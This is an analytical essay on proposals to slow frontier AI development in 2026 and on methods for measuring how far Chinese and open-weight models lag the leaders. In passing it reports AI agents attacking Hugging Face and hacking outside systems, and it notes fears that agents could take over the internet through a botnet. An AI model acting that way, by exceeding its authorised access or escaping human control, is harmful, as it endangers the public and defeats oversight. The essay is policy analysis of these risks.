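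The third premise, uncertainty, may or may not make a slowdown more dangerous, depending on what the leader would otherwise have believed. It seems to favour speed because a leader that might be only a month ahead could soon be overtaken if it slowed down. The table shows the risk of losing the lead under three beliefs about catch-up time, assuming the leader gets no warning that the follower is approaching.

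| Leader's belief about its catch-up time | One-month halt | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 months | 0% | 0% |
| Between 0 and 2 months, all equally likely | 50% | 100% |
| Between 0 and 24 months, all equally likely | 4% | 25% |

The leader in the last row is the least certain of where its rival is. A short halt is riskier for it than for a leader that knows it is a year ahead, but much less risky than for one that knows the race is close. The halt changes who is ahead only if the rival is very close behind, and this leader has no particular reason to believe that it is. If it assumes so anyway, it may be overestimating its rival, as American officials did in the late 1950s when they feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Uncertainty is a good reason to keep a slowdown short and to measure the lead better, but a poor reason to go as fast as possible.

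Supporters of speed can reply that even a 4% chance of losing everything is too high. That is a fair point if the rival's victory would be as bad as human extinction, because a one-month halt would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about four percentage points to be justified. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. If the true figure were close to 10%, one month of safety work would have to remove around 40% of the risk, which seems like a lot for one month.

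The calculation changes greatly if falling behind is usually survivable. If only one in ten lost leads ended in disaster, the halt would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about the lead therefore matters less to the decision than the first premise does.

### The risks of going faster

A leader that refuses to slow down takes risks as well. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey the Chinese state when he writes about China. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies and economies. Amodei can answer that he fears both outcomes, and that Chinese developers would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. That answer is a reason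 to keep a careful country in front, but it doesn't justify making that country less careful.

Going faster may not save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. He argues that if a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the United States could lose little or no speed overall.

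Rivals may also attack. States have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, either would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres, but might take the risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts sabotage. China might see a large American lead as a "closing window", in Bauschard's phrase, and act while it still could. The first premise is the best argument for racing, but the danger of attack or sabotage is also greatest if that premise is true and the rival believes it.

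### Would rivals keep going?

Bessent offered no evidence that China would refuse to pause, though Chinese commentators sometimes sound as if it would. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". But Gao was promising to resist American dominance, and he did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race may help to create one, as each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

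If the leader slows down, a rival that depends on its work could have to slow down too, even if it wants to keep its pace. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But o1's success showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may cause its rivals to speed up too. This does not hold for every technology, since some countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment for decades.

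Bessent himself has not treated Chinese restraint as hopeless. In November he announced a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of these measures limits how fast either country may develop AI. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

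## The view that rivals can slow down only together

If every rival slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. People who want common limits therefore think such limits could satisfy Trump and Bessent as well as Amodei. They also think nothing else will be enough, because safety work needs more time than any leader can spare.

Their argument depends on how long the leader's lead is and how long the leader would have to delay reaching some dangerous level of capability. Suppose the leader would reach that level in 12 months and the follower nine months later, and that the follower does all its own research.

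| | Leader arrives | Follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 21 |
| Leader alone takes 6 extra months | Month 18 | Month 21 |
| Leader alone takes 24 extra months | Month 36 | Month 21 |
| Both take 24 extra months | Month 36 | Month 45 |

A leader that is nine months ahead can spend six extra months on safety work and still arrive first. If it spends 24, the follower arrives 15 months before it, without having done any of the extra work. If both take 24 extra months, both have time for that work and the leader is still nine months ahead.

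The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Even if that is right, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of that time. The argument that rivals can slow down only together is weaker if Parrack is right that computing power gives the United States a lead of several years. It is stronger for a single leading company, because its American rivals are only a few months behind.

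### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Proposals for a joint slowdown predate the term "pacing". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The same year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too.

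Anthropic revived the idea on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly Anthropic's models were improving at AI research. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 Anthropic's best model made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 its Mythos model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

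Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They thought one company pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would change which company was in front but would not start the wider public deliberation they wanted.

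Critics doubted both the danger and Anthropic's promise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that humanity has survived the three years since the Future of Life Institute's letter, and that American unemployment is only 4.3%. But low unemployment is weak evidence about whether people could control much more capable models. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

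The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked only for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could more easily sign it. Mowshowitz reproduces a July 28 count in which signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but no one from xAI. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that the total later passed 1,300.

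Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance, but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

Also in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body. It would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

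On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

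1. Each company gives independent evaluators employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles.

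Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours all four of the biggest American AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. The three men agreed on slowing down more than on how to do it, since each had his own idea of who should do the checking.

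Trump dismissed the companies' fears, but he hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of these promises limits how fast a company can develop AI.

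The most detailed proposals came on November 30, when Amodei published his second essay and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs a few hours later.

### What each plan would limit

Amodei's September plan left open what the limits would be. In November he proposed five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

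- **Risk assessments:** companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits:** a government agency or a licensed outside organisation tests the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company gives them employee-like access.
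- **A waiting period:** for 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend the period.
- **Capability thresholds:** the authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Only the last two are meant to slow progress itself, although the power to block a model could also have that effect.

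In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

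OpenAI's proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Pachocki, who introduced the idea on November 22, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without approaching the next threshold, unless the other tests OpenAI wants to use caught the improvement.

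The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, in which the United States and China negotiate a deal to slow AI development. Its fallback, Plan B, applies only if negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down to gain more time.

| Plan | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who enforces it |
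|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | The rate of unchecked progress | Governments, with evaluators checking |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No limit on pace | The companies' own boards |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier, under US law | Use of new models for AI research, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | A government agency |
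| Altman and Brockman | Companies that adopt the standards | How far AI exceeds human intelligence | Nobody named |
| Plan A | The United States and China | The pace of AI development | The governments that make the deal |
| Plan B | American companies | Pace, as far as the lead over China allows | The US government |

### Would an American slowdown be enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree on much of this. Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and calls the waiting period promising. The two sides disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Because he rarely mentions international coordination, Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.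 Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work.

By Lifland's own estimates, the proposed law might gain little time. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he calls the assumptions generous. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

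The United States could probably delay by two to five months without China's agreement and still stay ahead. If a year of extra alignment work is enough, the United States might manage that alone too, with a longer waiting period or stricter thresholds. If the work takes five years, it can stay ahead only by slowing China as well, unless its lead is as long as Parrack believes. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long alignment will take. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make AI safe enough.

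They also disagree about what to do first. Amodei rejects a pause, whereas Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The route to Plan A therefore begins with a unilateral slowdown. If China would need about a year to catch up and negotiations failed after six months, the United States would start Plan B with around half of that year gone. A pause might still be a good bet if it made a deal much more likely, but AI has no precedent for estimating whether it would.

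Their last disagreement is about what to limit. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's thresholds, which depend on how safe a model is. To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to count computing power rather than judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Lifland expects companies to contest such judgements because the science of assessing a model's risks is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust each company to judge its own risks.

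### Antitrust law and self-interest

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact among AI companies to develop models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett identified this problem in 2023. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September so that companies could agree on limits. Altman replied the next day that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

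The size of the legal obstacle depends on what the companies want to agree on. They can exchange test methods and warnings about incidents without restricting anyone's output, and the White House accord already commits them to regular meetings on standards. Agreeing to limit progress is much riskier legally. If Congress set the limit, the companies would not have to agree on anything, so Amodei's November proposals largely avoid the problem.

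A law raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply with Amodei's rules, which would keep newcomers out. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

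Amodei's proposals partly address this. They cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to comply until it came close to the leaders. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they obey the federal rules. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to ask for either. The conflict of interest among evaluators is harder to dismiss, though a government that licensed them could set rules about who funds them.

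But a successful joint slowdown would benefit the leaders even if nobody intended it to. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is in front stays in front, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning. This advantage would be difficult to remove, because leaders accept common limits partly to keep their position. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and leaving Amodei in charge of the pace, but not to slowing down. He thinks regulation can change companies' incentives.

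### China's objection

Xi called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had given them some reason to think so, because he wants to negotiate with China while keeping its companies short of advanced chips, and in November he backed three bills to tighten export controls.

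Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei's language makes cooperation harder. He thinks China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though he concedes that the study did not look at political leaders. He would rather the two sides began with what both stand to lose.

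The New Indian Express also doubts that chip controls will lead to restraint. It cites a mathematical model in which greater fear of a catastrophe makes a trailing country stop racing, but having fewer chips does not.

Amodei can reply that chip controls protect the American lead if talks fail. The AI Futures Project's Plan B would also try to slow China down, but only after a serious attempt at a deal. The order matters because restrictions that come before an offer are easily mistaken for the whole policy. The Global Times complained about American dominance and China's exclusion, which is different from refusing limits that bind both countries equally. China's agreement to a hotline is modest evidence that it will cooperate on reciprocal terms. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that other countries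 could join later.

### Promises without enforcement

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is evidence against relying on a company to oversee itself. An outside auditor may do better, but the accord does not say what happens to a company that ignores the auditor.

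The accord's defenders can point out that companies were able to sign it immediately, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law. Its text also allows the commitments to become law later. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

OpenAI's November proposal has a similar weakness. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies do not lose ground to careless ones, but a voluntary standard cannot prevent this if a careless company does not adopt it. They do not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be. Amodei thinks only a law would get widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

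The US government has already restricted access to finished AI models. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. To enforce a joint slowdown, governments would also have to limit training and research inside the companies, and the United States would need China to do the same.

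## Measuring the lag from the scores of released models

How long the United States could slow down without China's agreement depends partly on how far behind China is. Nearly all published estimates of this lag compare released models, because outsiders can test them and know their release dates. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and seven months. Much of the spread comes from how researchers convert scores into months, and most of the rest comes from which tests they use.

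### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to compare models. Each benchmark covers only some abilities, and most have scores for only some models. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model gets one number, its ability. Each benchmark gets two numbers: its difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which describes how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores at once. The usual formula is:

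expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives these scores:

| Model's ability | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The first ten points of ability raise the score by 23 percentage points, but the last ten raise it by only 7. Two strong models can therefore score almost the same on an easy test even if one is well ahead. The ECI corrects for this by including each benchmark's difficulty in its formula.

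The best-known alternative, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of benchmark scores, and the firm chooses both the benchmarks and the weights. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but prefers the ECI for general ability. The ECI also has limits, since it reduces many abilities to one number and can only include existing benchmarks.

An ECI point has no fixed meaning either. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the scores it published in May 2026, those two models are less than 3 points apart. Scores can shift when new benchmark results come in, so comparing point gaps across versions of the index is risky.

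### From scores to months

The next step is to plot each competitor's best score so far against time. Each line stays flat until a new model beats that competitor's record, then steps up. The vertical distance between the leader's line and the follower's is the capability gap. The calendar lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's latest score back to the point where the leader's line reached that score.

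scaling01 did this for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, and gave it a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. No American model had exactly that score. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, was just below it and GPT-5.4, from March 5, was above it. Counting from March gives a lag of 4.4 months, and counting from February gives 5.3. Another option is to fit a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. Trend lines use more of the data and depend less on the dates of single releases, but they hide sudden changes. If Kimi K3 was a real leap, the trend line makes China look further behind than it was.

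All three figures are calendar lags. scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7 with an estimated score of 161. If China's trend continues, that would happen in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On Moonshot's own trend, it would happen in December 2026, after 8.6 months.

| Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
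| ECI, back to the first American model above it | 4.4 |
| ECI, back to the last American model below it | 5.3 |
| ECI, distance between trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, Moonshot's projected wait for Mythos Preview's level | 8.6 |
| ECI, China's projected wait for that level | 11 |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, distance between trend lines | 2.9 |

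The longest of these is about nine times the shortest, although they describe the same model in the same month. The projected waits assume that the follower keeps its pace after the leader has stopped, so they may not be what a leader needs to know before it halts.

Errors in the scores add more uncertainty. The 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's May data, the low end is about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the high end with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore be between just under three months and about seven. This range is probably too wide, because some errors affect every model. If a misleading benchmark raises both the leader's score and the follower's, the gap between them changes little.

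Another approach is to measure the time between a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer's service, first passing a certain score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The result can depend heavily on the benchmark. On a broad index, DeepSeek's R1 reached the level of OpenAI's first reasoning model in 130 days. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that on WeirdML, a private benchmark, no open-weight model had matched o1 after 11 months. Averaging over many scores makes the result depend less on any single one. However, the average leaves out scores that open-weight models haven't yet matched, so it understates the lag when their progress has stalled.

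### Why 8 points can be four months

According to Epoch AI's figure from May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed one between January 1 and May 28. These numbers do not seem to fit together, because at the frontier's recent speed 8 points would take more than six months. Epoch AI puts that speed at 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would take 6.9 months. A trend line that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year, or 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12).

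A four-month lag reflects only the leader's latest progress, so a long-run average would be the wrong speed to divide by if the frontier had recently sped up. The closed models in Epoch's data did not improve fast enough to gain 8 points in four months, which would take a speed of 24 points a year. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a speed of 14 points a year.

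Most of the difference comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent closed record-holder that this model had plausibly matched. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each sample. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having caught up. A model that is probably somewhat worse can pass this test. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months from the simple conversion.

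Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long ago closed models were at the same level, while four months is closer to a cautious lower figure. A leader that mainly fears being overtaken could reasonably plan with four months, but quoting it as the most likely lag makes followers look closer than they probably are.

Faster progress at the frontier may still matter in later data. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and about 18 without it. At 25 points a year, an 8-point gap takes less than four months to cross under any definition.

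The speed of progress also determines how large a gap in ability a month of lag represents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and finds open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In Mozilla's data, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled every four months, which is scaling01's estimate for software tasks, the same lag would mean tasks more than twice as long. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz's best guess was that Kimi K3 was six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but he added that "the months are denser now". A lag can therefore shrink in months while the follower falls further behind in ability.

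### Open-weight models and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models is not the same as China's lag, though people often use one to measure the other because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American, while Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, is Chinese and closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

On the ECI, open-weight models were on average three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have been on average seven months behind American ones since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The Chinese lag is longer partly because the strongest open-weight model was sometimes American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Epoch may also have used a stricter rule for when a Chinese model counts as matching an American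 one, which would exaggerate the difference.

Which lag matters depends on the danger. A government that fears China will overtake it needs to know the lag of Chinese models, including closed ones. Someone preparing for attacks by criminals needs to know the lag of open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Recent estimates for open-weight models differ in what they measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes the same comparison using Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),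 covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for hacking and for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Published in 2026 | Source | What it compares with the closed frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on the ECI, January to May | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| June | yaroslavvb | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
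| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking | 4–7 |
| September | Mozilla | Open-weight models on task length | 4.4 |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 3.1 |

Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than every lag in the table, so the disagreement between the estimates hardly matters for a pause that short. But a six-month halt is longer than some of the lags and shorter than others, so which estimate is right matters a great deal.

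GLM-5.2's measured lag depends on the task. On the general index it was 3.4 months behind. On 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, and it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Still, a leader worried about autonomous attacks would learn more from the network result than from the general index.

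AISI found that the hacking lag, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. It warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's longer figure from October would fit with open-weight models progressing slowly towards those jumps, but Epoch used different tests, so the two results do not establish a trend.

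The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but that it was behind the American frontier.

### Lags between American companies

American companies are much closer to one another, and their order can depend on which models count as released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, with an ECI score of 156.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on March 5, so Anthropic was six weeks behind. But Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on April 7. If scaling01's estimate of its ECI score, 161, is right, Mythos Preview was better than anything OpenAI had released, and Anthropic was ahead.

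The order also depends on how long each model is allowed to work on a problem. Mowshowitz reported in November, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the leading models were tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, but that Claude Fable 5.2 led when run at its maximum effort setting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2, so it was eight days behind at either setting. The setting only affects whether OpenAI had caught up once Astra was released.

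These lags are shorter than Amodei's estimate of a few months between the leading American companies. They also support the worry that one company cannot slow down for long by itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is as long as the April gap and more than five times as long as the November gap.

Not every American company is this close to the front. When Artificial Analysis introduced the fifth version of its index in October, Anthropic's best model scored 58 and OpenAI's scored 57, but Google's scored 50, only 4 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

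### Irregular releases

A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its trained parameters on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

Measuring the lag on a single date is misleading because the lag grows between the follower's releases. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months and is two months behind on each release day. Its lag then grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. Measuring only on release days gives half the average lag. Epoch avoids this by calculating the lag for every day and taking the average. Raschka reports both the lag on the release day and the current lag, which also shows the difference.

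The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Raschka uses the day a model's trained parameters became public. But Artificial Analysis (2026) had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, and using that date would give a lag of 56 days instead of 64.

Trend lines across irregular releases are even less reliable. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index and got December 3 as the date when open-weight models would catch up completely. He did not take the prediction seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found a lag of 93 days. He used a different index, so this does not test the prediction exactly, but a complete catch-up should have been visible on both.

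### Errors in the tests

When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, replacing it with a harder one separates them again but makes old models harder to rank. yaroslavvb notes that version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, in use in June 2026, gave models from 2023 such low scores that their order was partly noise.

DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, shows how much this can matter. On version 4.1, it matched Claude 3 Opus, which put it 9.8 months behind. SemiAnalysis used benchmarks from each period and found that V3 had matched GPT-4o, which was about seven months old. The ECI reduces this problem by linking old and new tests through models that were scored on both, but the links are reliable only if there are enough of these models.

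Developers can also distort the measurement by training their models towards particular tests. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise public scores. If so, public scores make the lag look shorter than it is.

Artificial Analysis bases 60% of the new version of its index on tests with private questions or answers. With that version, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Developers tuning open-weight models to public tests could have produced this result. However, the new version also contains harder tasks and different subjects, so tuning may explain only part of the change. Its effect would be better measured by giving the same models public and private tests of equal difficulty in the same subject.

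Uneven progress across benchmarks can look like tuning to the tests even when it isn't. Dborin found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. Developers may have concentrated on coding because customers pay for it, in which case the progress is real but limited to coding. An index that weights coding heavily will then show followers catching up faster than one that doesn't.

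Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents. On FrontierMath, which Epoch ran itself, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Using the same independent tests for every model largely removes this selection.

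Testing some models with more effort than others can make the measured lag too short or too long. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) than testers use for its American rivals. This makes the lag look shorter. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

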